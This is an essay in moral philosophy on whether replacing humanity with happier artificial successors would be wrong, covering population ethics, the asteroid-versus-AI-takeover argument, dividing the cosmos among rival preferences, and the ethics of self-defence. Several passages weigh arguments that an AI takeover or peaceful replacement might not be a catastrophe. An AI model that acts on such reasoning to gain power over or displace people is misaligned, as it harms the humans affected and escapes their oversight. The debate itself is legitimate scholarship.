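People moved towards the total view when they reflected. Even so, they did not rate a billion people at half the top level of happiness as better than a thousand people at the top level, although the billion had half a million times as much happiness in total.

It isn't clear how much we can learn from these answers. In an experiment where two happy populations had equal totals, only 35% of participants worked out the totals correctly. Reinstein, summarising two expert evaluations of the research, reports that one evaluator had only "weak confidence" in the finding that people aren't neutral about new lives, because their answers may depend on which other populations they can choose from. The second evaluator suspected that some of the answers were close to random,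 and added that an average of conflicting moral positions may not be anyone's view. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none.

Still, the results give little support to either side. The view that new happy lives count for nothing seems to be a minority one, and so does the maximiser's view that a thousand times as many lives are a thousand times as good. None of the experiments covered replacing one kind of being with another.

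### Minds that get more out of resources

In 1974, the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being so good at turning resources into welfare that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Carl Shulman and Bostrom suggested in 2020 that some artificial minds might be like this. They could be cheap to run and live through hundreds of subjective years in a short time.

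Suppose that the resources for one happy human life could support ten artificial minds, each with a hundred times as much welfare. Replacing one person with ten such minds raises total and average welfare. It is also an improvement under prioritarianism, the view that gains matter more when they go to people who are badly off. For example, a prioritarian might add up the square roots of everyone's welfare. If the person's welfare is 1, the person contributes 1 to the sum, while the ten minds contribute 10 each. If this replacement improves the world, so does each further one, and the best world contains no humans.

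Of the usual welfare-based theories, only a strict person-affecting view blocks the first step. But that view implies that replacing people with artificial minds isn't worse, because on that view nobody can rank the world of people against the world of such minds.

A newer theory, group prioritarianism, tries to show that it would be worse without appealing to any value besides welfare. It applies the prioritarian idea to groups:

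value of an outcome = *g*(welfare of the artificial minds) + *g*(welfare of human beings)

Here *g* is a function that rises more and more slowly, so extra welfare matters less when it goes to a group that already has a lot. The supporting examples do not involve machines. A nature reserve would give 100 polar bears five units of welfare each, while a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 people one unit each. Many people would choose the reserve, even though the mall produces twice as much welfare. Concern for a badly off group could explain this choice, and could also explain why a society might owe reparations to a group whose members are no longer poor.

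If artificial minds get 1,000 times as much welfare from any given resource and *g* is the square root, the best division gives them 99.9% of everything and human beings 0.1%. If *g* is the logarithm, each group gets half. The theory doesn't specify which function to use, so it implies that people should get something but leaves the amount almost entirely open.

The theory also needs an account of what a group is. It reverts to something like the total view if everyone belongs to one group, and to ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group. A plausible suggestion is that a grouping matters when it helps explain large differences in welfare, as the difference between people and these minds would. But a defender also has to rely on judgements about which distributions are fair to decide which groups count, and the theory was meant to support those judgements.

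Counting groups separately leads to a further problem. Suppose a society with 1,000 units of welfare starts mildly oppressing its bald members, so that they become a separate group with slightly under 500 units. If the score is the sum of the square roots of each group's welfare, it rises from about 32 to nearly 45. Oppression can't improve the world, so defenders add a rule that outcomes containing different groups can't be ranked. But that rule also implies that the oppression doesn't make the world worse.

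This rule makes the theory much less useful to someone who prefers Continuation. Only Replacement contains successors, so the two futures contain different groups and the theory can't rank them. Unlike a person-affecting view, it gives no grounds for condemning even the forced version. It helps her only after the successors exist, when it gives people a reason not to hand everything over to them. Dropping the rule would be no better for her, because with square roots Replacement would then score about 32 million and Continuation one million.

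### Weighting welfare by connection

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks takes a different approach. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that people and artificial minds should care about everyone's welfare in proportion to how closely each individual is connected to them. The value of an outcome from somebody's point of view is

*S* = Σ *c* × *w*

where *w* is an individual's welfare and *c*, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the person's identity that individual carries. Identity here means memories, values, relationships and other information that makes someone who they are. An egoist sets *c* at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, and a utilitarian sets it at the same level for everybody. Hendrycks thinks the right setting lies in between, and applies the formula to communities too. The mayor of Chicago, for instance, shouldn't sell the city's parks to pay for a digital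 utility monster, because the monster has no part in the life of the city.

To stop huge numbers of strangers from swamping the sum, Hendrycks divides the credit for any piece of information among all who carry it. Suppose that a community of *N* people admits *M* newcomers who share only generic things with it, such as a language, and that these make up a fraction *q* of the community's identity. The newcomers together add about

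*M* / (*N* + *M*) × *q* × (their welfare)

which can never exceed *q* times the welfare of one newcomer, however many arrive. They also take some of the credit away from existing members. If they are less happy than those members, the community's score falls. Hendrycks concludes that adding a vast, barely happy population is a loss, so the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow.

The score falls only because the newcomers are less happy. If they are equally happy, as the successors are, the credit passes from one carrier to another and the score stays the same. The case against Replacement therefore has to come from the part of the community's identity that the newcomers don't carry, which disappears when the last people die. If *q* is one-fifth and human descendants would keep the whole identity going, Continuation scores five times as much as Replacement. But successors more than five times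 as happy as human beings would reverse this, and the artificial minds described above are a hundred times as happy. The formula protects people well against large numbers of successors, but much less well against very happy ones. Hendrycks also offers a version in which extra welfare counts for less when someone is already doing well, which would give people more protection.

Hendrycks accepts that connections fade with time, so beings a million years from now will be almost strangers to people alive today. That is a reason to care less about most of the trillion later lives in Continuation. Successors who grew up with people and shared their history would also count for more than strangers do in the formula, so Hendrycks wants artificial minds to form such ties before they get much autonomy.

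The theory has an answer to the non-identity problem, since a community can care how well its identity fares in later people without knowing who they will be. It also has the unattractive implication that a community would have less reason to care about the welfare of a lonely man whose habits and opinions are like everyone else's, because he carries little that is unique.

### Asteroids and AI takeovers

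Many people who want to slow down AI development appeal to the argument in *Astronomical Waste* that safety matters far more than speed. A recent objection is that this argument applies to the risk from an asteroid but perhaps not to the risk from AI. An asteroid could leave nobody behind to build a civilisation, whereas AI systems that killed or overpowered humanity might build one themselves, and it might be full of good lives.

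If so, someone who cares only about total welfare can't assume that a takeover would be a catastrophe on the scale of the asteroid. The objectors think opposition to a takeover usually rests on partiality to the human species or on the interests of people now alive. They agree that it would be terrible for those people to be killed, but they compare the later absence of human beings to one generation dying out and another replacing it, as happens every century.

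They also argue that living people's interests may favour developing AI quickly. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI kills everyone, and that a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would cut each person's risk of being killed by AI by one percentage point. But about 68 million people die every year. If AI could have cured what killed them, some 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die because of the pause.

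These figures depend heavily on their assumptions. They assume that AI would start preventing nearly all deaths right away, which seems optimistic. If a pause lowered the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points a year, it would save more people now alive than would die because of the delay. The old and the young may also reasonably disagree, since a 25-year-old American man has only about a 4% chance of dying before he is 45. Someone who wants Continuation would be unwise to base her argument on calculations like these, because they give no weight to whether any humans live afterwards.

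Her opponents' suggestion that only partiality can justify a pause is weaker, because a total utilitarian could also have several reasons for one.

AI systems might not be conscious, and if they aren't, a civilisation of them may contain no welfare. But this doubt has to be very strong to defeat an argument about expected value. With the numbers in Replacement, even a 1% chance that the successors are conscious gives them ten times the expected welfare of the later human lives in Continuation. Many people who worry about AI also think consciousness depends on what a mind does, not what it is made of, which makes it harder for them to be nearly certain that AI systems aren't conscious.

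Conscious successors might still pursue nothing worthwhile. A mind could be able to suffer or enjoy its life and still fill the galaxy with pointless repetition, as Yudkowsky feared. The objectors reply that people run factory farms, and nobody has shown that AI systems would have worse values. Systems that learn from human writing might also pick up much of what people care about. Critics answer that a new human generation is much safer, because children share far more with their parents than any AI is likely to.

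Neither side can prove its prediction, which gives a total utilitarian a reason to wait. Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed applies just as much to the probability that successors would have good lives. If ten years of research could improve their prospects even slightly, a total utilitarian should accept the delay, whether or not they prefer human beings. The objectors can reply that the same reasoning might have delayed the industrial revolution, but people in 1750 could hardly have learned much by waiting, whereas researchers can study AI systems before giving them more power.

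These reasons are all doubts about whether the successors would really live good lives, so they don't apply to peaceful Replacement as defined here. Someone who still prefers Continuation without those doubts must give some weight to the future being human. Some people who want to slow AI down openly say that they do. They add that each generation inherits obligations from the last and can't meet them by handing everything over to someone else.

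Opponents compare this to nationalism, in which people value the survival of the nation above the welfare of its citizens. They think most people would rather have everyone alive enjoy a hundred wonderful years and then give way painlessly to sentient aliens than have everyone suffer for two years and die in pain so that new human beings could follow. That is probably true, but the first option also spares everyone alive a painful death and gives them 98 more years, so the choice shows only that people care more about those benefits than about the survival of the species. They may still want the species to survive, just as a parent who would let the family name die out to save her children from torture may still want grandchildren.

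Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks who "us" refers to when people warn that AI may kill us all, and why the word couldn't include AI systems. A total utilitarian has no special reason to exclude them. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs. Someone who admits to being partial to humanity can reject that gamble without showing that the AIs would be unconscious or unhappy. But they can no longer use the asteroid argument as their own, because the enormous losses in it are losses of welfare, regardless of who would enjoy it.

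## Dividing the future among conflicting preferences

So far, the argument has mostly been between one woman who prefers Continuation and one maximiser. A real decision would involve billions of people, many of whom would want something different from both. If all their preferences have standing, somebody has to say how much each one counts.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The Hungarian-American economist John Harsanyi gave a famous answer in 1955. He represented each person's preferences by utilities, numbers that are higher for outcomes the person likes more and that also show which gambles the person would take. He assumed that people choose consistently between gambles, that society should do the same, and that if everyone is indifferent between two options, society should be indifferent too. He proved that society must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

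*W* = Σ *w* × *U*

where *U* is one person's utility and *w* is the weight that society gives that person.

Suppose 7 billion of the people alive today prefer Continuation and 3 billion prefer Replacement. If everyone's utility is 1 for the future they prefer and 0 for the other, and all the weights are equal, Continuation wins by 7 billion to 3 billion. But if the minority care three times as much as the majority, Replacement wins by 9 billion to 7 billion.

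Harsanyi's proof leaves open how much weight each person's preferences get. People's choices can't show that one person cares three times as much as another, because doubling every number on one person's scale leaves it describing exactly the same choices. The seemingly fair rule of running everyone's scale from 0 to 1 would, in forced Replacement, give a woman who stands to lose half her life no more weight than a man who is mildly curious about the successors.

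Many economists refuse to compare strengths of preference between people. Ng defends such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. The unit is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, and it counts the same for everybody. This seems a reasonable way to compare a headache with a holiday, but it is less useful for preferences about the distant future, because people who want humanity to last for a million years won't be there to notice whether it does.

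### Who counts, and who can add to the count

Baum (2024) explains in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that anyone who combines people's values must first decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to add them up. These decisions can't be left to society as a whole, because there is no fact about what society wants until someone has made them. For example, elections and markets both combine people's preferences, but rich people's preferences count for more in a market.

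In the example above, the choice between the two futures depends heavily on whose preferences count. If only people alive today count, Continuation wins. If everyone who might live counts, the successors outnumber all human beings by almost a thousand to one, and they would presumably vote to exist. A third rule would count whoever ends up existing, but then each future could win a vote among its own inhabitants, so the rule wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

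One simple rule for dividing the future is to count only human beings. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, considers this rule for a world that people already share with intelligent AI systems whose values differ from theirs. (Clippy is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.) He thinks excluding such systems because they aren't human is speciesism. He thinks it is no better to exclude them because their values would make the future worse by our standards, since the same reason would exclude many human beings. Taken far enough, it would exclude everyone except whoever designed the rule.

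People can also change the result by changing who exists. Baum imagines someone who wants an AI system to follow his own moral views. If the system follows the combined values of everyone alive, he can get his way by killing everyone who disagrees with him or, without violence, by creating people who agree with him. Having 4 billion extra children would take a long time, but if minds can run on computers, the 3 billion who prefer Replacement might copy enough like-minded voters within hours.

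Bentham's Bulldog thinks something like this is a good way to hand decisions over to AI. If digital minds had political rights, they could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions, which Bentham's Bulldog considers entirely in keeping with the liberal tradition of extending rights. It may be right to extend rights to minds that already exist, but doing so also gives anyone who wants to win a vote a reason to create more of them.

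One safeguard is to fix each side's total weight on a certain date, so that new minds share the weight of whoever made them. This stops the copying race. It also means that a woman with five children leaves each of them a fifth of a vote, which no democracy would accept. We also can't forbid people to influence the total, because, as Baum points out, teaching moral philosophy influences it too. He concludes that we need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and that we can't get one by adding up everyone's values.

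### Preferences about other people's shares

Some preferences may not belong in the sum. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that utilitarians who want to treat people as equals should count personal preferences, which are about what a person gets for themselves, and leave out external preferences, which are about what other people get.

In one of Dworkin's examples, a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 100 people want to swim, 150 want to see plays, and another 100 never swim but want the pool because they admire athletes. If every preference counts, the pool wins by 200 to 150. Dworkin thought this was unfair to the theatregoers, who lose because swimmers are more popular. In a nastier case, a white man with no illness of his own wants scarce medicine to go to white patients. If his preference counts, a black patient's chance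 of treatment depends on what other people think of that patient.

Dworkin called this double counting. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that the swimmer and the admirer are two people who each count once, and that ignoring the admirer's preference means not counting him at all. Dworkin's later version of the argument seems to me harder to answer. Suppose many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. A utilitarian who gives weight to this wish has to treat Sarah as if she were entitled to extra weight, although his theory starts from the idea that nobody is.

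Dworkin's rule is hard to apply to the far future because almost every preference about it is external. The woman wants other people to exist after her death, and the maximiser wants the successors to exist. If neither preference counts, only the preferences of the future inhabitants are left, and we are still trying to decide who those inhabitants will be.

The economist Amartya Sen found a related problem in 1970. His example involves two men, one prudish and one not, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

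| | Likes best | Second | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | Nobody reads it | He reads it himself | His neighbour reads it |
| The neighbour | The prude reads it | He reads it himself | Nobody reads it |

Most of us would say that each man should decide whether he himself reads a book. So if the choice is between the prude reading it and nobody reading it, the prude decides not to read it. If the choice is between his neighbour reading it and nobody reading it, the neighbour decides to read it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the neighbour, since the prude wants to protect his neighbour from corruption and the neighbour thinks the book would do the prude good.

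It is then better for the neighbour to read the book than for nobody to read it, better for nobody to read it than for the prude to, and better for the prude to read it than for the neighbour to. Whichever outcome we choose, another is better by a principle we have accepted. Sen proved that no rule can follow unanimous preferences, give at least two people a private choice of this kind, and work for every possible set of preferences.

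The easiest solution is to let each man decide for himself whether to read the book, and to ignore his preference about whether the other reads it. The neighbour then reads the book and the prude doesn't, although both would have preferred the reverse. They could sign a contract to swap, but somebody would have to check that the prude actually read it. Two settlements in space could face the same problem if each cared more about how the other lived than about its own way of life.

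### Boundaries

Carlsmith calls preferences like the prude's "meddling preferences". He imagines the world divided into spheres that properly belong to different people, including their bodies, homes and property. A meddling preference is about what someone else does within their own sphere. Carlsmith thinks decent people mostly don't enforce such preferences, though he doesn't claim that people should have none.

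Carlsmith's main example is a group of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, honest and scrupulously law-abiding, but they spend their spare money on making paperclips, which fill their garages and back gardens. Carlsmith thinks a liberal society has no more reason to interfere with them than with people who collect stamps or watch bad television while drunk. A utilitarian would have to regret all these hobbies, because the same time and money could produce more happiness. Carlsmith says this kind of theory "is no respecter of boundaries", because it judges even what people do in their own back gardens by its effect on total welfare.

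He then makes the example harder. The paperclip lovers are cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and their numbers grow quickly. Without cheating or threatening anyone, they gain more power than all other groups combined. Everyone else is richer as a result and keeps plenty of space to live as they like, but most of the universe's resources will become paperclips.

Carlsmith thinks this would be a "catastrophic waste of potential", but very different from an attack. You may defend yourself against someone who comes to kill you in ways that you couldn't use against a rival who has merely bought more land. Competing with the paperclip lovers for unclaimed galaxies is more like racing another country to settle an empty island, and the galaxies were never ours.

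The idea of a boundary separates two wishes that a woman who prefers Continuation may not have distinguished. She may want human beings to go on living and having children, which is a wish about humanity's own sphere. She may also want no successors to live anywhere, which looks like meddling unless the successors have taken something from people. The maximiser is meddling if he wants to use the human beings' share for something better. On this account, forced Replacement is an invasion. Peaceful Replacement is harder to place, because it depends largely on why no more children are born. Secretly sterilising people would cross a boundary, but no one crosses one if people simply stop wanting children.

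Boundaries can't protect everything that happens inside them. No one may torture a child in private at home, and Carlsmith would extend this to digital minds on a home computer. But he thinks preventing cruelty is a much better reason to interfere than improving on a dull use of resources. He imagines someone who wakes up in a civilisation of peaceful aliens who make paperclips all day and neither suffer nor enjoy much. The newcomer should probably leave them alone, even if he is strong enough to take over and would use their factories to produce more happiness.

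Carlsmith admits that he has no settled view on when something comes to belong to someone, or on whether rich paperclip lovers should pay taxes to help poor staple lovers. He also accepts that respect for boundaries doesn't guarantee a good future. Everyone could obey the law while love, beauty and even consciousness disappeared, and people who want those things to last need enough power to look after them.

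### A division by region

People can respect boundaries by leaving one another's property alone, but nobody owns the distant galaxies yet. Dividing them may be easier than it sounds, because people want different parts of the universe.

Suppose one party, the locals, cares only about the nearest 0.1% of all resources. Another party, the expanders, values all resources equally, wherever they are. The table shows how much each party gets of what it wants.

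| Arrangement | Locals | Expanders |
|---|---|---|
| Locals take the nearest 0.1%, expanders take the rest | 100% | 99.9% |
| A coin toss decides who takes everything | 50% expected | 50% expected |
| Each takes half of every region | 50% | 50% |
| Expanders take everything | 0% | 100% |

Dividing by region is much better for both parties than tossing a coin or cutting every region in half. The Nash bargaining rule, a standard one, picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If they would otherwise toss the coin, dividing by region gains the locals 50 percentage points and the expanders 49.9, and giving the expanders any of the nearest region would lower the product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which equalises each side's gain as a fraction of the most it could gain, gives the locals very slightly less, at 99.95% of the nearest region. The essay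 *Stratified Utopia* applies both rules to two parties who each value their favourite region 100 times as much as the other region, and finds that each party gets its favourite.

So far, Continuation and Replacement have been the only two possible futures. Suppose people could divide the resources with their successors, and that a human life uses as much as a successor's. If all the resources support 10<sup>15</sup> later lives, people could keep the nearest 0.1% and have 10<sup>12</sup> later human lives, as many as in Continuation. The rest would support 999 trillion successor lives. Total welfare would be 1.00001 × 10<sup>15</sup>, the same as in peaceful Replacement, so someone who ranks futures by total welfare would have no reason to object. If successors used resources more efficiently than people do, dividing the resources would reduce total welfare, but by no more than 0.1%.

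If the future is divided, a woman who only wants humanity to continue gets everything she wants. Most of the conflict in the earlier arguments came from assuming that one side had to get the whole future.

### Three proposals

Several writers have proposed divisions along these lines. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that human beings could keep "unfettered control over the solar system and a big slice of resources", while philosophically skilled AI systems decide what to do with the rest. The essay points out that most people care little about distant space, particularly as it will take a very long time to reach. They might still mind if the best use of that space turned out to be an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

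Reserving the solar system for people is in tension with the same essay's suggestion that digital minds should have votes. If those minds outnumber people by a quadrillion to one, a figure the essay takes from Bostrom, they could vote to take back the solar system whenever they liked. The human share would need protection that no majority could remove.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives people more room. In their example, most of society has ordinary moral views and a smaller group believes in total utilitarianism. The majority turns the Milky Way into its idea of utopia, and the utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy. Carlsmith, citing Ord, estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are reachable, so the utilitarians give up one galaxy, compared with 20 million under the 0.1% in our table.

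Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, begin with what they call the Difficult Question, whether to replace humans with something superior if all humans would die. They propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for existing life and optimising the rest of the cosmos for some conception of moral value. They reject speciesism and admit that they can't refute someone who wants to optimise Earth too. But their plan also protects life on Earth if an AI misunderstands its instructions and fills the galaxies with smiley faces, provided the boundary between Earth and the rest of the cosmos holds. They add that a deal along these lines could prevent a war between people who want advanced technology and people who fear it.

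The size of the universe isn't enough to make a bargain work, although it makes all three proposals look generous to both sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that the parties gain most when they want different things. Two parties who both value all resources equally, and who think each other's projects worthless, are in a much worse position, because their shares add up to 100% and no division can give both of them nearly everything.

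People who almost agree can be the hardest to satisfy together. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie can probably strike a better bargain with Claudia than with Bob. Sometimes a single project can serve two views, as when people who value only bliss and people who value wisdom create beings who are both very happy and very wise, but there is no known way to combine the worship of rival gods like this.

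When the bargain is made also matters. Most people today would be satisfied with a good life for themselves and their families, and they might give up the distant galaxies for very little. Once they are a million times richer, they may have everything they want nearby and start wanting galaxies too, whether for noble purposes or to outdo a neighbour. The utilitarians would therefore do well to bargain early. It is less clear whether the locals should agree, since they might be selling something that they or their children will later want.

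### Preferences about what happens everywhere

Dividing the future by region can't satisfy people who care about what happens in every region, or who want opposite things in the same one. Suppose Asha wants wild ecosystems left alone and Tom wants animal suffering to end. If they split the Earth between them, Asha loses half the wilderness and animals go on suffering in the other half. If Tom's only wish is that no animal should suffer anywhere, the split gives him nothing.

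A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* raised almost exactly this case. The author replied that people who see nature as a place of horror usually care about the total amount of suffering, and so would care far more about distant space than about Earth. So if a thousand planets could have wild ecosystems and Asha cares only about Earth, Tom could leave Earth alone in return for a promise that nobody will spread predators and parasites to the other 999, which would give him 99.9% of what he wants.

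The deal fails if Asha also wants life to spread, or if Tom thinks that leaving one planet of animals to suffer is like leaving one town of people enslaved. *Stratified Utopia* concedes that contested holy places are a more common difficulty. Some people would mourn if the Temple were never rebuilt on Jerusalem's Temple Mount, others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it, and spare galaxies would not help either group.

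Tom's wish is hard to dismiss as meddling, because Asha doesn't own the animals. If they have standing themselves, Tom is speaking up for victims, like a neighbour who reports cruelty to a child. Carlsmith asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory but leaves the question open. Dworkin's rule would exclude both Tom's and Asha's preferences as external, but that wouldn't settle what to do about the animals.

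Some people also object to using the distant galaxies at all. Baum and Owe discuss the view that the natural processes of the cosmos have value even where nothing lives, and that it would be wrong to impose ideas from Earth on other worlds. They doubt that this value outweighs what people could create there. Someone who disagrees would not consider a plan that preserves one small region and converts everything else a compromise.

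### Threats and unequal power

Someone who knows what others care about can use it to extort them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who cares about them a great deal. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Bob would be worse off than if Alice had never appeared, whether he gave in and lost resources to projects he thinks worthless or refused and she carried out the threat.

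Even rare threats can ruin a generous division. Suppose Bob thinks the worst use of any resources is a thousand times as bad as the best use is good. If carried-out threats put just 0.1% of all resources to that worst use, they cancel out, for him, everything good in the other 99.9%. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that people with sound values would be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their share to extortion. They aren't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented extortion.

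The bargain also assumes that neither party can take what it wants. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that countries racing to build superintelligence should agree to share its benefits, because a certain 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. That is clearly true for most people, but a party that values every slice equally is indifferent between the two. The expanders in our table would prefer a certain 99.9% to a fight they had a 95% chance of winning. If their chance of winning were 99.95% and fighting used up almost nothing, a purely calculating expander would fight.

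The locals could also fall behind without a fight. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so whoever first collects a good part of it could outgrow everyone else without attacking anybody. By then the expanders might have nothing to gain from an agreement except the satisfaction of keeping their word. A division is therefore easiest to obtain while both sides can still refuse, which is a reason to settle rules for space before anyone is able to settle space. (What the locals may do if somebody breaks the rules is a separate question.)

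Power can be too concentrated for a fair bargain, even among humans. If only a handful of people decide, most views have nobody to represent them. But under majority rule, a majority that cares slightly about banning an activity can outvote a minority who care about that activity more than anything else.

### Those not yet born

Nearly everyone the division affects is absent when the parties agree to it. Baum and Owe accept that this makes any consensus among those present less just. They suggest that other people might represent the absent, but a representative can't easily speak for both future humans and future successors, because the decision determines how many of each there will be.

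The locals' descendants may want quite different things. If in a thousand years they come to value all resources equally, a deal that gave their ancestors 100% of what they wanted will leave them with 0.1%. As a partial remedy, *Stratified Utopia* suggests that people near Earth who would have had better lives elsewhere could move to a more advanced region when they die, if they would approve of this on reflection. But the essay also proposes keeping people near Earth from learning about the outer regions, so that ordinary life still seems worthwhile to them. People who don't know what their ancestors gave away can hardly complain about it, which makes the secrecy look worse.

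Dividing the future by time would treat descendants even worse. Humans could have the whole universe for a million years, and then the expanders would take over. The people alive on the last day would face something very like forced Replacement, which is partly why *Stratified Utopia* rejects the idea.

Agreements could instead lapse unless people renew them. *How to Make the Future Better* recommends this for decisions about space and the rights of AI systems, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The founders of Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements and negotiated permanent ones later, which helped to persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. A lapsing agreement suits the locals much less well if the other side is growing, because if the term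 were 19 years, they would have to ask to keep Earth every 19 years, from neighbours who might eventually outnumber them a thousand to one.

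## What one may do to defend a preference

An agreement to divide the future is worth little to the weaker side if that side can do nothing when the stronger side breaks it. How far anyone may go in defence depends on what they are defending. A woman who prefers Continuation does no wrong by having that preference, but acting on it affects other people, who have their own rights and preferences.

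### From arguing to force

She could argue for Continuation, vote for it, refuse to help with Replacement, bargain with the people who want it, obstruct them, or attack them. Each step interferes with other people more than the one before, so she needs a stronger justification for it.

A person needs hardly any justification to argue for her preference, because her listeners can ignore her and the maximiser is just as free to argue back. She mustn't lie, though, because people she has deceived haven't made up their own minds.

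Voting gives her a small share of power over others, so it matters what she votes for. She may vote against spending public money on successors, but a vote to ban her neighbours' harmless hobbies would enforce a meddling preference.

A person usually has the right to refuse to help, because her work and her money are her own. An engineer who turns down a job building successors wrongs nobody, unless she had promised to take it. The main limit on this right is the duty to rescue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of Sally, who lets a man drown because she doesn't want to get her shoes wet. Some philosophers think that he may throw a rock at her so that she falls in, and then use her body to drag himself to safety, even if piranhas eat one of her fingers. But the duty to rescue doesn't require anyone to create successors, because until somebody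 creates them there is nobody to rescue.

When she bargains, she may offer what belongs to her and withhold it if the other side refuses, but she may not threaten to do something she has no right to do. The other side may refuse even when a lot depends on its agreement. McMahan, in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners* (2014), recalls that the Soviet Union wanted a piece of Finland to defend Leningrad against the Nazis, and offered a larger piece of its own territory in exchange. The Finns refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. More than a million civilians later died in the siege of Leningrad. Almost everyone outside the Soviet Union thought the Finns were right to fight. McMahan suggests they could have been right even if the Soviets had a compelling reason to take the land.

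Obstruction means stopping people without hurting them, for example by disabling a machine. It is harder to justify than refusing to help because the people being stopped may have a right to do what they are doing. If a city demolishes houses to build a road, it owes the owners compensation, but the owners may not forcibly keep the builders out. Force that injures or kills people needs the strongest justification, and the usual one is self-defence.

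### Carlsmith's two worries

Carlsmith separates two worries about AI systems whose values differ from ours. One is that they will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that they will gain enough power to shape the future by their own values, leaving it almost worthless. People often combine these into a single worry about AI with the "wrong values", but the two call for different responses.

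Self-defence answers the worry about killing and stealing. If someone breaks into your house to murder you, you may kill him if you have to, although you may not kill an innocent stranger even to save your own life. Self-defence doesn't obviously answer the worry about influence, because a rival who gains power lawfully, like the paperclip lovers, takes nothing that belongs to you. Someone who attacks peaceful rivals to get the future she prefers is the aggressor. Carlsmith points out that the more differences in values we accept as grounds for violence, the more we are asking for either violence or a world where everyone shares the same values.

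Someone who forces Replacement on others looks like the murderer in the house, while a peaceful Replacement that everyone had agreed to would be lawful influence. But the maximiser can deny that he is like a murderer, because he takes half of each person's life for the sake of 10<sup>15</sup> others. If he is right about their importance, he may be justified. Philosophers disagree about whether people may defend themselves against someone who is justified in killing them.

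### The villagers and the bombers

McMahan discusses five airmen fighting in a just war. They are about to bomb a military target, which is the only way to save 100 civilians from enemy soldiers. The explosion will throw debris over the border into a neutral country and kill the five inhabitants of a small village. The airmen don't want to kill the villagers, but McMahan assumes they are justified in dropping the bomb, since they will save 20 people for each one they kill. May the villagers use their anti-aircraft gun to shoot the plane down?

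Most people McMahan has asked say yes. He defended that view in a 2005 paper, but he now thinks the answer is probably no.

McMahan does think the villagers may do less drastic things. They may refuse to save the civilians if the only way to do it is to bring about their own deaths. If they had a remote control that could jam the plane's bomb doors without hurting anyone on board, they could probably use it, even though the 100 civilians would then die. Jamming the doors would prevent a rescue, which McMahan thinks is much less serious than killing. If the man trying to murder you is a surgeon who will save two patients tomorrow with operations nobody else can perform, you may still kill him in self-defence, but not with a grenade that would also kill two bystanders.

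Even jamming the doors isn't always permissible. McMahan thinks the villagers would have to let the bomb fall if enough civilians were in danger. A neutral stranger who found the remote control shouldn't use it, because his own life isn't at stake and he would be saving five people instead of 100.

Shooting down the plane is different because it kills five people who have a right to live. One could justify it by saying that the airmen lose that right by threatening the villagers, just as an ordinary murderer does by threatening his victim. McMahan replies that anyone, including the enemy soldiers whose crimes made the mission necessary, would then be allowed to shoot them down to protect the villagers. The airmen would also have no right to defend themselves.

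Some philosophers, including Uwe Steinhoff, still think the airmen have lost their right. Steinhoff argues that the airmen would owe the villagers compensation for any injuries, while the villagers would owe the airmen nothing. McMahan answers with a case in which a passer-by breaks into an empty house and takes some insulin to save a stranger in a diabetic coma. McMahan thinks the diabetic should pay for the insulin because he benefits from it. Even if the passer-by did owe the money, it would have been wrong for the owner to injure her to stop her from taking the insulin.

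### Quong's permission to favour one's own life

Another justification for shooting is that the villagers may give their own lives extra weight. The philosopher Jonathan Quong explains this idea in Public Ethics Radio's *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012), using Robert Nozick's example of someone falling towards you from a great height. If you do nothing, he will crush you and survive, but you have a ray gun that can vaporise him. He has done nothing wrong, so he hasn't lost his right to live, but Quong thinks you have an agent-relative permission to fire. This resembles Scheffler's prerogative, except that Quong allows people not only to keep what they have but also to kill for their own sake.

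Quong limits the permission by forbidding people to use one another. If you vaporise the falling man, you are no better off than if he had never been there. If you grab a bystander and hide behind her, you benefit from her presence, and Quong thinks that is much worse.

McMahan objects that this limit isn't strict enough. Suppose you can escape a murderer only by crossing a narrow, wobbly public bridge where a woman is sitting. You could shake the bridge until she fell to her death. You wouldn't be using her, since you could escape just as well if she weren't there, but hardly anyone thinks you may do it. Quong replies that she was there first, so you would be using a space to which she has a claim, but that seems a strained explanation of why killing her is wrong.

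The number of people killed raises a further difficulty. Most people who accept Quong's kind of permission also think that killing someone deliberately is harder to justify than killing someone as a side effect. So if the villagers may deliberately kill five airmen, they should also be allowed to jam the bomb doors even if this kills six bystanders as a side effect, but few people would accept that.

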